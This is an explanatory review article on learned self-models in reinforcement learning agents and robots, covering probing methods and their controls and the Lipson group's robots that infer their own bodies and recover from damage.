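# Self-location and body self-models in reinforcement learning agents and robots

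## What a self-model is and how researchers look for one

A self-model is a learned representation that predicts an agent's own state, its body or the effects of its actions. The agent may be a physical robot or a program in a simulation. The representation may be an explicit model that engineers can inspect, or a pattern spread over the activations of a neural network. A robot arm that has learned how far it can reach has a self-model in this sense, and the term does not imply consciousness. Researchers have mostly looked for self-models in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error.

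### The learning loop

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook sets out the reinforcement learning scheme in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each discrete time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward along with the next state. Its goal is to maximise total reward over the long run. Many tasks divide into episodes, each running from a reset to an end state or a time limit. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it receives into an action, and training adjusts the policy to increase reward.

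Suppose a simulated robot moves around a walled grid, five squares by five. Columns are numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, and rows 1 to 5 from south to north. The robot earns one point for each step it spends on an unmarked charger at (5, 5). Each episode lasts 50 steps and starts with the robot at (2, 2), facing east. At each step, the robot may turn 90 degrees left or right, and then either advances one square or stays put.

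If the robot receives its coordinates and heading, it needs nothing else to choose well. If it instead receives only a picture of the three-by-three patch around it, turned so that its front is at the top, the nine inner squares look identical. The task is then partially observable, and a policy that depends only on the current picture cannot treat (2, 2) and (4, 4) differently. Recurrent memory, a network state carried from one time step to the next, can supply the missing information. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a similar foraging task in which the agent has a 9-by-11 view of a 96-by-96 arena. The agent performed markedly worse when a memoryless network replaced its recurrent one.

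The textbook treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so a robot's motors, linkages and sensors all lie outside the agent. By that convention, a robot's model of its own arm is a model of part of its environment. Work on self-models instead counts the body as part of the agent. Because the body is environment in the textbook's sense, a network that learns to predict its environment well will also learn facts about its body, whether or not anything inside the network distinguishes the body from other objects.

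### Position, body, effects and time

An agent may represent at least four things about itself. The first is self-location, meaning its position and heading. The second is its body, which for the grid-world robot might include, in some episodes, a trailer that fills the square behind it. The starfish-shaped robot of 2006 inferred its own body plan in this sense. The third is what its actions do, for instance that "advance" moves it one square unless a wall is in the way. The fourth is how many of the 50 steps have passed. An agent can represent some of these without the others. For example, a robot that reads its coordinates from a beacon can get its position without any information about its actions, and a simple step counter tracks time but not location.

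A forward model is a function that predicts the next state or sensation from the current state and an action. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* describes the version that neuroscientists attribute to the brain, which takes as input an estimate of the body's current state and a copy of the outgoing motor command. An inverse model computes the command that would produce a desired result. In the classic theories that *InFoRM* reviews, the nervous system compares predicted with actual sensory feedback and corrects the movement. For the robot at (3, 2) facing east, a forward model predicts that "advance" leads to (4, 2). When a wall blocks the robot, the model must predict that "advance" leaves it in place, so even this small model combines facts about the robot with facts about the room.

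An agent can represent position in an egocentric or an allocentric frame. In *Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation*, Wolbers and Wiener (2014) define an egocentric frame as centred on the observer and oriented by the observer's heading, and an allocentric frame as external to the observer. For an agent at (2, 2) facing east, the charger at (5, 5) is three squares ahead and three to the left. After the agent turns left, the charger is three squares ahead and three to the right, but its allocentric coordinates are still (5, 5).

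Wolbers and Wiener also point out that many popular navigation tasks require no self-location. In the Morris water maze, a rat must find a platform hidden under opaque water, but it can see all the landmarks from anywhere in the pool and work out the platform's location directly from them. A lamp over the charger would let the grid-world robot do much the same, so skill at reaching a goal is weak evidence that an agent encodes its own location.

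### Path integration

When nothing in view gives position away, an agent can still estimate it by adding up its own movements. This is path integration, and one line describes the update:

new position = old position + R(heading) × movement

Here the movement (*f*, *l*) is relative to the robot, *f* squares forward and *l* squares to the left, and R rotates it into floor coordinates. With the heading θ measured anticlockwise from east, the rotated movement is (*f* cos θ − *l* sin θ, *f* sin θ + *l* cos θ). In the three steps below, the robot starts at (2, 2) facing east and moves forward one square each time, so (*f*, *l*) is always (1, 0).

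| Step | Turn before moving | Heading | Rotated movement | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0° | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | left | 90° | (0, 1) | (3, 3) |
| 3 | left | 180° | (−1, 0) | (2, 3) |

The robot ends one square north of its start. Errors in the estimate persist. If the estimate misses the first left turn, it moves to (4, 2) and then (4, 3), two squares from the robot's true position, and the wrong heading means every later move will be added in the wrong direction.

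*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used a task that rewards this calculation. An agent on a one-dimensional track received its speed and a few yes-or-no signals, such as whether it had reached the reward zone. Its speed varied at random whenever it chose to go, so counting its own actions would have given only a rough position. Without landmarks, the best strategy was to integrate speed and compare the result with a learned estimate of the reward's location.

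### Reading a network with a probe

Researchers usually test whether a trained network holds such an estimate by fitting a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts a variable from the network's activations. They run the agent for many episodes without further training and record the network's hidden state and the agent's true position in the simulator at every step. They fit the probe on part of the record and test it on the rest. Consecutive steps are nearly identical, so a split that scatters neighbouring steps between the two parts makes the test too easy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a linear probe to 512-dimensional hidden states from the first three-quarters of each episode, tested it on the final quarter, and compared its error with that of a baseline based on average displacement.

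They fitted separate probes for allocentric and egocentric coordinates. That comparison can be informative because converting between the two means multiplying by the sine and cosine of the heading, which a linear probe cannot do. In some experiments, however, they also trained the agent to output its position. A good probe score in those experiments mainly shows that the extra training worked, and gives little evidence about whether foraging alone would have produced a position signal.

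A probe result can support three claims of different strength: that information about the agent can be decoded from its activations, that the agent uses this information, and that the information concerns the agent as distinct from the world. To support the first claim, the probe must succeed on held-out data and beat suitable controls. To support the second, researchers must change the network's activity or weights and observe the effect on behaviour. To support the third, they must test the agent in a situation where its own state and the state of the world vary independently.

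### How a probe can mislead

Suppose the grid-world robot receives its coordinates as input. A probe on its hidden state will probably find position perfectly, and so will a probe on the raw input. The result shows only that the network has not thrown its input away. The three-by-three picture leaks less, but it does leak. If the robot visited every square and heading equally often, blind guessing would be right 4 per cent of the time. The picture distinguishes open floor, wall and corner, which is enough to raise the best guess to 12 per cent. A probe on the hidden state has to beat 12 per cent before anyone can credit the robot's memory. (Agents trained to navigate blind, with no picture at all, are the limiting case.)

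Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues turned this comparison into a general method in *Conditional probing* (2021), which measures what a representation adds beyond a baseline. Another approach is to probe for information that is no longer in the observation. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) did this with a simulated aircraft that had to keep clear of others. The aircraft's current position scored 0.80 to 0.86 on the paper's decodability measure. Its position ten steps earlier and its distance from the nearest intruder at that time still scored 0.72 to 0.84, and at thirty steps the scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.64. This is reasonable evidence of memory, though an aircraft's position ten steps ago is close to its present one, so the present position may account for part of the score.

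A probe can also score well simply because the robot visits some squares more often than others. A trained robot drives to the charger and stays there. If it spends 60 per cent of its steps at (5, 5), a probe that ignores its input and always outputs "(5, 5)" is right 60 per cent of the time, fifteen times the nominal chance rate of 4 per cent. Researchers can correct for this by reporting the accuracy of that constant output as the baseline, or by computing accuracy for each square and averaging the results, which lowers the constant output's score to 4 per cent.

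An untrained-network control applies the same probe to a network with random weights. Luo and colleagues (2024) fed views of a virtual room to image-recognition networks and fitted linear regressions to the activations. The regressions recovered location, heading and distance to the nearest wall well above chance, even when the networks had random weights. The journal *eLife* judged direct evidence for the study's conclusion incomplete, but the decoding result alone makes the control necessary. For a recurrent agent, the control should replay the trained agent's recorded observations, because a random policy would also change which places the agent visits.

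A probe can also learn the task itself rather than reveal what the network has encoded. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in a vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. They called the gap between accuracy on the real and random labels selectivity. A linear probe on the language model ELMo scored 97.2 per cent on real labels and 71.2 on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that such a control is a trivial task best solved by memorisation, and they argued for using the strongest available probe. Part of the dispute is over what "decodable" should mean. If the question is whether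 the information exists in any form, the strongest probe is the right one. For self-models a simple probe is often more informative, because the layer that turns hidden state into action is often simple as well.

A control for the grid world has to target the suspected shortcut. The random-label control does not carry over directly, because renaming the 25 squares leaves the probe's task just as hard. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a targeted control for language models. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same point in the reasoning, and all 50 main probes beat it. The equivalent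 for the robot is to shuffle true positions among moments with identical pictures. A probe that uses only the picture will do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

### From decoding to use

These controls cannot show that the agent relies on what the probe finds. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its success establishes only a correlation. The review describes experiments with mixed results on whether models use what probes find. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, which improved the model's performance on examples that tested subject–verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly fitted linear probes and deleted the directions the probes found, and some easily decoded properties mattered little to the model's predictions.

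Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* defines use more strictly. A system uses information only if reducing that information, while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, makes the system's output worse. This is hard to test because one hidden state carries position, heading and time together. A fair test on the robot would delete the directions that encode position from its memory in one run and an equal number of random directions in another, then compare how often it still reaches the charger.

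Harding also requires that a representation can be wrong, which suggests a stricter test. An experimenter could edit the memory of a robot at (2, 3) so that the probe reads (4, 3). If the robot steers by that estimate, it should stop two squares west of the charger, unless it sees a wall and corrects the estimate. Biologists have run the equivalent experiment on desert ants. When they pick up an ant on its way home and put it down elsewhere, it walks in the direction that would have led to the nest from where they picked it up.

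### Information about the agent itself

The ant's estimate guides its behaviour, but Hauser (2026), in *Thinking of Oneself as Someone*, argues that it is not a self-representation. The ant stores a distance and bearing to the nest, and nothing in that record stands for the ant. A fruit bat with a cognitive map does represent itself, in Hauser's view, because it places itself and a fruit tree in the same frame of reference and connects the item standing for itself to sensation and movement. Hauser also counts forward models of the body, since they represent the body's actual state among other possible states. This standard is philosophical and open to dispute, but researchers can test whether a network encodes the agent and other things in comparable terms and treats the agent's entry differently.

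*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) supplies part of such a test. Each agent received its own state, one of three values, only at the first step. Probes decoded that state from the agent's memory with perfect accuracy at all ten steps. Their accuracy on the other agent's state was at chance (0.334) until messages arrived, and reached 0.999 after two rounds of messages. The memory therefore held both states, obtained from separate sources, but probing alone does not show whether the agent handled its own state differently from its partner's.

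Researchers can use the grid world to test whether a network encodes the position of the body it controls or only the position of a particular robot. Two identical robots share the floor, the network sees both in an overhead picture, and its actions drive robot A. A probe will easily recover both positions. Halfway through an episode, the experimenter switches the controls to robot B without any signal in the picture. A code for robot A's position will keep following A, but a code for the position of whichever body the agent controls should move to B once B starts responding to the agent's actions. Editing that code should then change how the agent steers B.

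## 2006 to 2019: robots that infer their bodies from their own movements

For most robots, engineers measure the links and joints, write a mathematical model of how the robot moves, and use that model to plan its actions. The model becomes inaccurate if the robot's body changes, such as when a leg snaps or a gripper bends. Between 2006 and 2019, Hod Lipson and colleagues, first at Cornell University and later at Columbia University, built robots that created such models themselves from their motor commands and the sensor readings that followed.

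Psychologists and neuroscientists have a related idea, the body schema. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* describes it as a representation in the brain that combines vision with proprioception, the body's sense of its joint angles and movement, and that helps plan movements towards a goal. Roboticists borrowed the term. *Robot End Effector Tracking Using Predictive Multisensory Integration*, following a review by Hoffmann and colleagues, divides robots' body schemas into explicit ones, in which each part of the model corresponds to a part of the robot, and implicit ones, such as a lookup table or a neural network.

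Designers often give a robot much of the information about its body in advance. According to *Learning and Acting in Peripersonal Space*, Hersch and colleagues told a humanoid robot which joints connected to which segments before it learned the rest. Sturm and colleagues let an arm work out which links mattered, but gave it visual markers that showed the position of every joint. The Cornell robot had to work out how its parts were connected without any picture of itself.

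### The starfish robot

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson described a starfish-shaped robot with four legs, eight limb segments and eight motorised joints. Joint sensors only confirmed that each joint had reached its commanded angle, so all the evidence about the robot's shape came from the tilt of its main body. The researchers supplied a physics simulator and the number of segments. They left open how the segments connected, allowing any flat arrangement, including chains and branching trees.

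The robot began with a random movement and recorded the resulting tilt. An evolutionary algorithm, which copies the better candidates with random changes and drops the worse ones, then looked for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way, keeping a population of 15. A second search looked for the movement on which the 15 bodies' predicted tilts disagreed most, and the robot carried out that movement. The first search then resumed, looking for bodies that matched both tilts. After 16 physical movements, a third search tried out gaits on the most accurate simulated body, and the robot walked with the best gait.

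In *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience*, Bongard and Lipson (2014) describe the simulated bodies as forward models and the search for gaits as an inverse model. They add that the robot's exploratory movements look random to an observer, although the robot selects each one for the information it should yield. The aim was to limit the number of physical trials. Bongard told Scientific American, in *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*, that a planetary rover cannot risk hundreds of thousands of trials, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

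### Why disagreement is a good guide

A much simpler machine, seen from the front, is a flat plate 20 centimetres wide with a leg at each edge. Each leg either folds away or points straight out from the underside of the plate. In candidate body A, both legs are 10 centimetres long. Candidate B is the same except that its right leg is 5 centimetres long. The plate's tilt is the angle whose tangent is the difference between the lengths of the two extended legs, counting a folded leg as zero, divided by 20.

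| Action | Tilt if A is right | Tilt if B is right | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold both legs | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Extend the left leg only | 27° to the right | 27° to the right | 0° |
| Extend both legs | 0° | 14° to the right | 14° |

Only the last action can distinguish the candidates. If the robot performs it and reads a tilt of 13° to the right, B is wrong by 1° and A by 13°, so the search drops A and tries variations on B. A right leg of 5.4 centimetres would fit the reading exactly. So would a normal right leg with a left leg of 14.6 centimetres, because this action reveals only the difference between the legs. Extending the left leg alone would now distinguish these two candidates, because one predicts a tilt of 27° and the other 36°. The most useful action depends on which candidates remain, so the robot has to choose again after every reading.

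Bongard and colleagues tested whether this choice mattered by comparing it with two baselines. In one, the robot performed 16 random movements and then modelled its body. In the other, it alternated between moving and modelling, but still moved at random. Each version ran 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it, with roughly equal computing effort.

| | Random movements, then modelling | Random movements alternating with modelling | Movements chosen by disagreement |
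|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body plan | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

With so few runs, chance could fairly easily produce the difference between 13 and 7. The differences in model error are much more reliable because they are several times larger than sampling error would explain, but the best method still found the wrong body plan more often than the right one.

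The robot can measure how much its candidate models disagree, but it cannot check them against its true body. Across the 30 runs, disagreement had a moderate positive rank correlation with true error (0.425). The researchers took the model from the run whose candidates agreed most and ran the gait search 30 times in it. When the robot performed the 30 resulting gaits, it consistently moved forward, though not exactly as far as predicted. Thirty random movement sequences did not consistently move it forward.

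The lower part of one leg then came off. No sensor registered the loss directly, so the robot could infer it only from tilts of its body that the old model did not predict. This was easier than the original problem because the search started from the best model of the intact body, kept its layout of how the parts connected, and adjusted only the lengths of the segments. According to Scientific American, the robot had moved somewhat like an inchworm when intact, and afterwards it hobbled.

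*ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems* describes the robot as choosing among a limited number of given hypotheses about its body. This is fair, but the number is large because eight segments can be arranged in many ways. The robot also may not have been fully self-contained. Bongard and Lipson describe onboard orientation sensors, while Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, state that an external camera recorded the orientation.

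The engineers built a specific place in the system for this self-model, so they could inspect it directly without a probe. There is little doubt that the robot used the model, since it derived every gait from it. The model could also be wrong, as it was after the damage until new evidence corrected it.

### Replacing the simulator with a neural network

The 2006 team considered using a neural network for the body model but chose an explicit model, which they could check by eye. They could also get a walking distance from it, whereas a network trained to predict tilt would output only tilt. The explicit model needed a physics simulator, so the robot did not learn everything from data.

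In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson removed the simulator. Their self-model was "task-agnostic", meaning that the robot learns about its body before anyone gives it a task. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), Columbia's announcement of the work, describes an arm with four joints that moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After a neural network had trained on these for less than 35 hours, its predictions matched the physical arm to within about four centimetres.

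The researchers then had the arm pick up objects and drop them into a receptacle. It succeeded every time when it could correct its estimate of its own position between steps, and 44 per cent of the time when it had to carry out the whole movement from the self-model without feedback. Small errors add up over a sequence of predictions, much as they do in path integration. The arm also wrote with a marker pen. To simulate damage, the researchers replaced one part with a 3D-printed piece that lengthened the arm and changed the angle of its gripper. The robot detected the mismatch, gathered data from new random movements, retrained its self-model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

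A companion study in simulation shows how such a network can learn. Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019), in *Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots*, recorded 100,000 random actions from each of several simulated bodies, along with the sensor readings before and after each action. The readings included joint positions and speeds, the body's velocity, and its roll and pitch. A recurrent network learned to reproduce the current reading, to predict the next one, and to predict a whole sequence from a starting state and a list of actions. For the sequence, training minimised

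L = (1/n) Σ mean((predicted state at step t+i − true state at step t+i)²), summed over i from 1 to n, with n = 100.

This term directly penalises the build-up of error, which matters because the trained network has to replace the simulator for long stretches. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained on this self-model. For each action the algorithm chose, the self-model returned a predicted next state, so only the state at the start of each episode was real. A four-legged robot learned to walk, and then to jump, from the same recorded data. The designers still wrote the reward for each task.

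The reduction in steps was largest when data were scarce. A simulated humanoid performed as well with 3,000 recorded steps as the algorithm did with a million steps of direct practice. With 100,000 recorded steps, the reduction shrank to a factor of ten for the humanoid and nearly vanished for a simple hopping robot. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared six simulated bodies in *On the origins of self-modeling* and found that the benefit of a self-model rose with the number of joints (R² = 0.90). Six bodies are weak evidence for a general law, but a physical robot with 12 motors also walked far better with a self-model than without one.

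In the experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the self-model was separate from any particular task, so one set of random movements could serve for both walking and jumping. They conclude more broadly that self-modelling separates a model of the self from a model of everything else, but their self-model was not separate from the surroundings. A network that predicts how fast a body will move when its legs push has learned about the floor, friction and gravity as well as the legs, and the experiments never varied the floor independently of the body. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) later used cameras to model the space that a body fills, in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026) continues this work.

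### Recovering without a diagnosis

Does a damaged robot need to know what is wrong with it? Koos and colleagues argued that it does not. Their robot had six legs, 18 motors and a hand-built simulator of its intact body, which it never updated. Their algorithm, T-Resilience, instead learned where the simulator could no longer be trusted. For each gait *c* that the robot tried, it calculated

discrepancy(*c*) = |distance in the simulator − distance on the real robot|.

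Suppose the robot has lost a leg. A gait that relies on the missing leg might cover 70 centimetres in the simulator but 10 in reality, a discrepancy of 60 centimetres. A gait that holds that leg in the air might cover 40 centimetres in both. From a few such tests, a regression model learned to predict the discrepancy of untried gaits from the pattern of feet touching the ground. The search then favoured gaits that were fast in simulation and had a small predicted discrepancy.

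Each run of T-Resilience took about 20 minutes and 25 tests on the robot. A standard gait covered 78 centimetres in three seconds on the intact robot, but at most 26 centimetres after any of five kinds of damage. The gaits that T-Resilience found after damage covered median distances of 30 to 65 centimetres. Koos and colleagues also re-implemented the 2006 method and ran it on three of the damaged robots. It took about 250 minutes per run and found no working gait, partly because it often inferred the wrong body and partly because gaits that worked in the simulator failed on the physical robot.

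That comparison is evidence against the 2006 method, but weaker evidence than it first appears, because proponents of a rival algorithm ran it, with five runs per condition, on a robot with more than twice as many motors and noisier measurements of tilt. It still suggests that inferring a whole body from a couple of dozen movements becomes hard as bodies grow more complex. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also found self-models most valuable for complex bodies, but they had far more data, with 1,000 steps in even their small datasets.

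In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) did most of the computation before the damage. They used a simulator of the intact robot to fill a map with about 13,000 gaits, arranged by how much of the time each of six legs touched the ground. After an injury, the robot tried the gait with the most promising predicted speed, measured its actual speed, and adjusted the predictions for that gait and its neighbours on the map. It stopped once a gait reached 90 per cent of the best speed predicted on the updated map. Across four kinds of damage, including the loss of two legs, recovery typically took about eight trials and a little over a minute. Median speeds after recovery ranged from 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.05 or less for the standard gait. A robotic arm with eight joints recovered from 14 kinds of joint damage, usually in under 30 seconds.

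The robots recovered without diagnosing the damage, but not without a model of the body, since both methods relied on an accurate simulator of the intact machine. Cully and colleagues, citing the 2006 work, note that a robot could discover this simulator automatically. The robot's map also ends up containing some information about the damage. After the six-legged robot lost a middle leg, the gaits on its map that still worked well were the ones that used that leg least. An engineer could probably work out from the map which leg was missing, even though nothing in the algorithm represented a missing leg.

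Another argument for diagnosis is that a robot sometimes cannot avoid using the damaged part. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) observes that one method of working around damage requires some of the intact robot's behaviours to still work, which is true mainly of complex machines such as humanoids and robots with many legs. An arm with four joints and a bent gripper has few alternatives, because almost every old command now puts the gripper in the wrong place. Koos and colleagues met a similar problem when their robot lost a hind leg. About half the test gaits tipped it over, and T-Resilience did not significantly outperform a simple local search. They suggested updating the self-model in such cases and then running T-Resilience on the new one.

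A map of fast gaits is also specific to walking fast, whereas a corrected body model can be reused for other tasks. Trial and error looks like the better choice if a robot only has to get back after damage, but identifying what changed is more useful if it has to keep doing varied work with its changed body.

### Claims about self-awareness

In 2006 the researchers suggested that their method might shed light on how animals form self-models, and that directed exploration might matter for "higher levels of machine cognition". By 2019 the claims had grown. Lipson told Quanta Magazine (2019) that he wanted to build intelligent aliens in the form of self-aware machines. In Evarts's announcement, Lipson conjectured that human self-awareness may have evolved because simulating oneself was an advantage, and he described the arm's ability as "on the path to machine self-awareness". When the camera-based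 work appeared, he told Columbia Engineering that self-modelling was "a primitive form of self-awareness", but "trivial compared to that of humans".

The experiments measured errors in centimetres, success at moving objects, distance walked and the amount of data needed. If "self-awareness" means only having an accurate predictive model of one's body, the robots had some of it by definition, and the word adds nothing to the measurements. The experiments did not test for anything more, such as recognising that a particular body is one's own. The starfish robot and the arm each learned from its own motor commands and the movements of a single body, so neither had to decide which of two moving bodies it controlled.

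## 2022 to 2026: robots that learn their body's shape and motion from cameras

The self-models of 2006 to 2019 predicted only a few numbers, such as the tilt of the main body or the position of a gripper. An arm that plans with such a model can move its gripper safely to a cup but knock over a bottle with its elbow. In a 2022 *Science Robotics* paper, Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict which points in space the robot's whole body occupies.

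### The occupancy field

An occupancy field is a function *f*(*x*, *θ*) that gives the probability that the robot's body fills the point *x* when its joints are at the angles *θ*. For example, a flat arm might have its shoulder fixed at (0, 0) and two thin links, each 20 centimetres long. The shoulder angle runs anticlockwise from the x-axis, and the elbow angle runs anticlockwise from the direction of the upper link.

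| Shoulder, elbow | Gripper position (cm) | *f* at (30, 0) | *f* at (20, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 0° | (40, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 0°, 90° | (20, 20) | 0 | 1 |
| 90°, −90° | (20, 20) | 0 | 0 |

Two of these poses put the gripper at (20, 20), and a model that predicts only the gripper's position gives the same output for both. But if a bottle stands at (20, 10), the arm hits it when the shoulder is at 0° and clears it when the shoulder is at 90°.

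To test a candidate pose for collisions, a planner samples points on the surface of an obstacle, evaluates the field *f* at those points for that pose, and rejects the pose if the body would fill any of them. A common search method, the rapidly exploring random tree, starts from the current pose and repeatedly extends a branch a short way towards a random pose, keeping only the extensions that pass the test, until a branch reaches the goal. In the example, the search might find that the straight arm can fold its forearm back beside the upper link, raise the shoulder and then unfold. The physical arm does not move until the plan is complete.

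The robot can also use the neural network to find joint angles that bring its body to a target. The network's output changes smoothly with its inputs, so the robot can start from many random poses and adjust the joint angles until the predicted surface of its body meets the target.

### Training with depth cameras

Chen and colleagues surrounded a small commercial arm, the WidowX 200, with five depth cameras, which measure the distance to each visible surface. The arm moved to 7,888 random poses over about 17 hours. At each pose, software merged the five views into a cloud of points on the arm's surface. The network took a point and four joint angles as input and learned to output a signed distance, which is zero on the body's surface and has opposite signs inside and outside it, so the sign shows whether the body occupies that point. After training, the network could predict the arm's shape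 from joint angles alone, accurate to about one per cent of the workspace.

The researchers set 100 simulated tasks in which the arm had to touch a ball without hitting a large block. The planner returned 95 routes that the self-model predicted to be safe, and 92 of them were safe. Each route took about seven seconds to compute.

They then unplugged one of the physical arm's motors, which left its joint stuck at 90°, and in a separate test attached a plastic stick to the gripper. The mismatch between predicted and observed shape showed that something had changed. To identify the change, the system searched for the joint angles whose predicted shape best matched a single observation, and compared them with the commanded angles. With the unplugged motor, the search always put that joint at about 90°, whatever the command. With the stick, the inferred angles agreed with the commands, so the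 mismatch had to come from a change in the body's shape. Updating the model took 50 new observations and about eight minutes of training.

The trial-and-error recovery methods worked without this diagnosis, but here the designers had narrowed it to two possibilities, only one of which could occur at a time.

### Training with silhouettes

*High-Degrees-of-Freedom Dynamic Neural Fields for Robot Self-Modeling and Motion Planning* (2023) removed the need for depth cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, used one ordinary camera in a fixed position. Their software reduced each picture to a silhouette, with 1 for every pixel that showed the robot and 0 for the background. They trained the model by comparing predicted silhouettes with observed ones.

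For each pixel, the method follows the line of sight from the camera and picks 64 points along it. The network outputs two numbers for each point: a density, which plays the role of occupancy, and a visibility, which is low where another part of the robot blocks the view. Then

predicted pixel = Σ density × visibility, summed over the points on the line,

and training minimises the average of (predicted pixel − observed pixel)².

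Suppose one point on a line has density 0.6 and visibility 1, another has density 0.9 and visibility 0.2, and all other densities are zero. The predicted pixel is 0.6 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.78. If the observed pixel is 1, the squared error is about 0.05, and training pushes the values up. If it is 0, the squared error is about 0.61, and training pushes them down much harder.

A single silhouette cannot show how far along each line of sight the body lies, but silhouettes from several directions can, because a background pixel means that no visible part of the body lies on that pixel's line. Hu and colleagues obtained these silhouettes with a fixed camera. When the arm turns its first two joints, the rest of the arm looks just as it would if the camera had circled around it. They therefore wrote the rotations of those two joints into the model as known formulas, and the network learned the effects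 of the other two. The paper's abstract says that the method eliminates the need for prior knowledge of the robot's kinematics, which is hard to reconcile with supplying formulas for two of the four joints.

Hu and colleagues recorded 12,000 images using two four-jointed arms. Early in training, the network tended to predict an entirely black image, which has a low error when most pixels are background, so they restarted such runs and trained first on the centre of the picture. On 2,000 unseen images, the network had a lower error than a baseline that returned the training image with the most similar joint angles. One of the arms also traced a spiral in the air and steered around an obstacle. The researchers simulated damage by replacing a link with a bent one. After they continued training on between 10 and 10,000 new images, the predicted shape matched the bent arm again.

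They measured prediction error only in two-dimensional images, because they had no independent measurement of the physical arm's three-dimensional shape.

### A camera that sees the floor

A fixed external camera cannot travel with a legged robot. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2025), in *Egocentric visual self-modeling for autonomous robot dynamics prediction and adaptation*, instead mounted a ground-facing camera on the front of a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Their network received five consecutive frames, covering about 83 milliseconds, and the previous and next motor commands. It predicted how far the body would move along three axes and how much it would rotate about each. This self-model is a forward model of movement and does not describe the body's shape.

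To walk, the robot ran 100 candidate commands through the model about five times a second, each time carrying out the one with the best predicted result. In simulated forward walking, the mean prediction error was 0.0031 with commands alone and 0.0024 with an inertial sensor, which measures rotation and acceleration. With the camera, it was 0.0014 to 0.0019, depending on the pattern on the floor.

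Hu and colleagues trained the network in a simulator and then ran it on the physical robot without further training. They describe this as learning without prior knowledge of the robot's body. The network received no such knowledge as input, but the simulator that produced its training data had to include a model of the body. Purely random movements were inefficient for training, so the researchers used variations on a gait already optimised for walking forwards. The robot could still use the trained model to turn and walk backwards.

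For the damage test, the researchers cut the last segment of the robot's right hind leg in half. The robot veered right, and a second network, which estimated its actual movement from the images, detected that this differed from the prediction. The robot then moved about for 30 minutes, collected 7,000 steps of data and retrained its self-model. With the new model, the damaged robot walked forwards again. Since its body was identical before and after retraining, the change in behaviour is good evidence that the robot uses the model.

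The method assumes that the ground stays still. If a floor slides backwards under a stationary robot, the camera records nearly the same images as when the robot walks forwards. The network can estimate the robot's own movement from these images only if nothing else is producing them.

### Jacobian fields and soft robots

An occupancy field needs joint angles as input. A soft rubber hand has no joints to measure, and its fingers can bend at any point along their length. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, replaced the joint angles with a picture. Their 2024 preprint, *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, called the method Neural Jacobian Fields. The network learns how each point in view would move after a small change in the motor commands:

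δ*x* = *J*(*x*, *I*) δ*u*

Here *I* is a single image, *x* is a point in space, δ*u* is the change in the commands and δ*x* is the resulting movement of the point. *J* is a matrix with one column for each motor.

Suppose the flat arm above has its shoulder at 0° and its elbow at 90°, and both motors turn by a further 0.01 radians. The shoulder moves the gripper by (−0.2, 0.2) centimetres and the elbow moves it by (−0.2, 0), for a total of (−0.4, 0.2). A point halfway along the upper link moves by (0, 0.1). Only the shoulder moves it, because the elbow's column is zero there. Both columns are zero for a point on the table. The field therefore shows which motor moves which part, without anyone having to list the parts.

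During training, each robot carried out random commands for two to three hours in front of 12 depth cameras. Software measured how each pixel moved between frames. The network predicted the movement from one camera's image, the method projected that prediction into another camera's view, and training reduced the squared difference between the projected and measured movement. After training, the system needed only one camera to control the robot. It solved for the command that would produce a desired movement, carried it out, took a new image and repeated this about 12 times a second.

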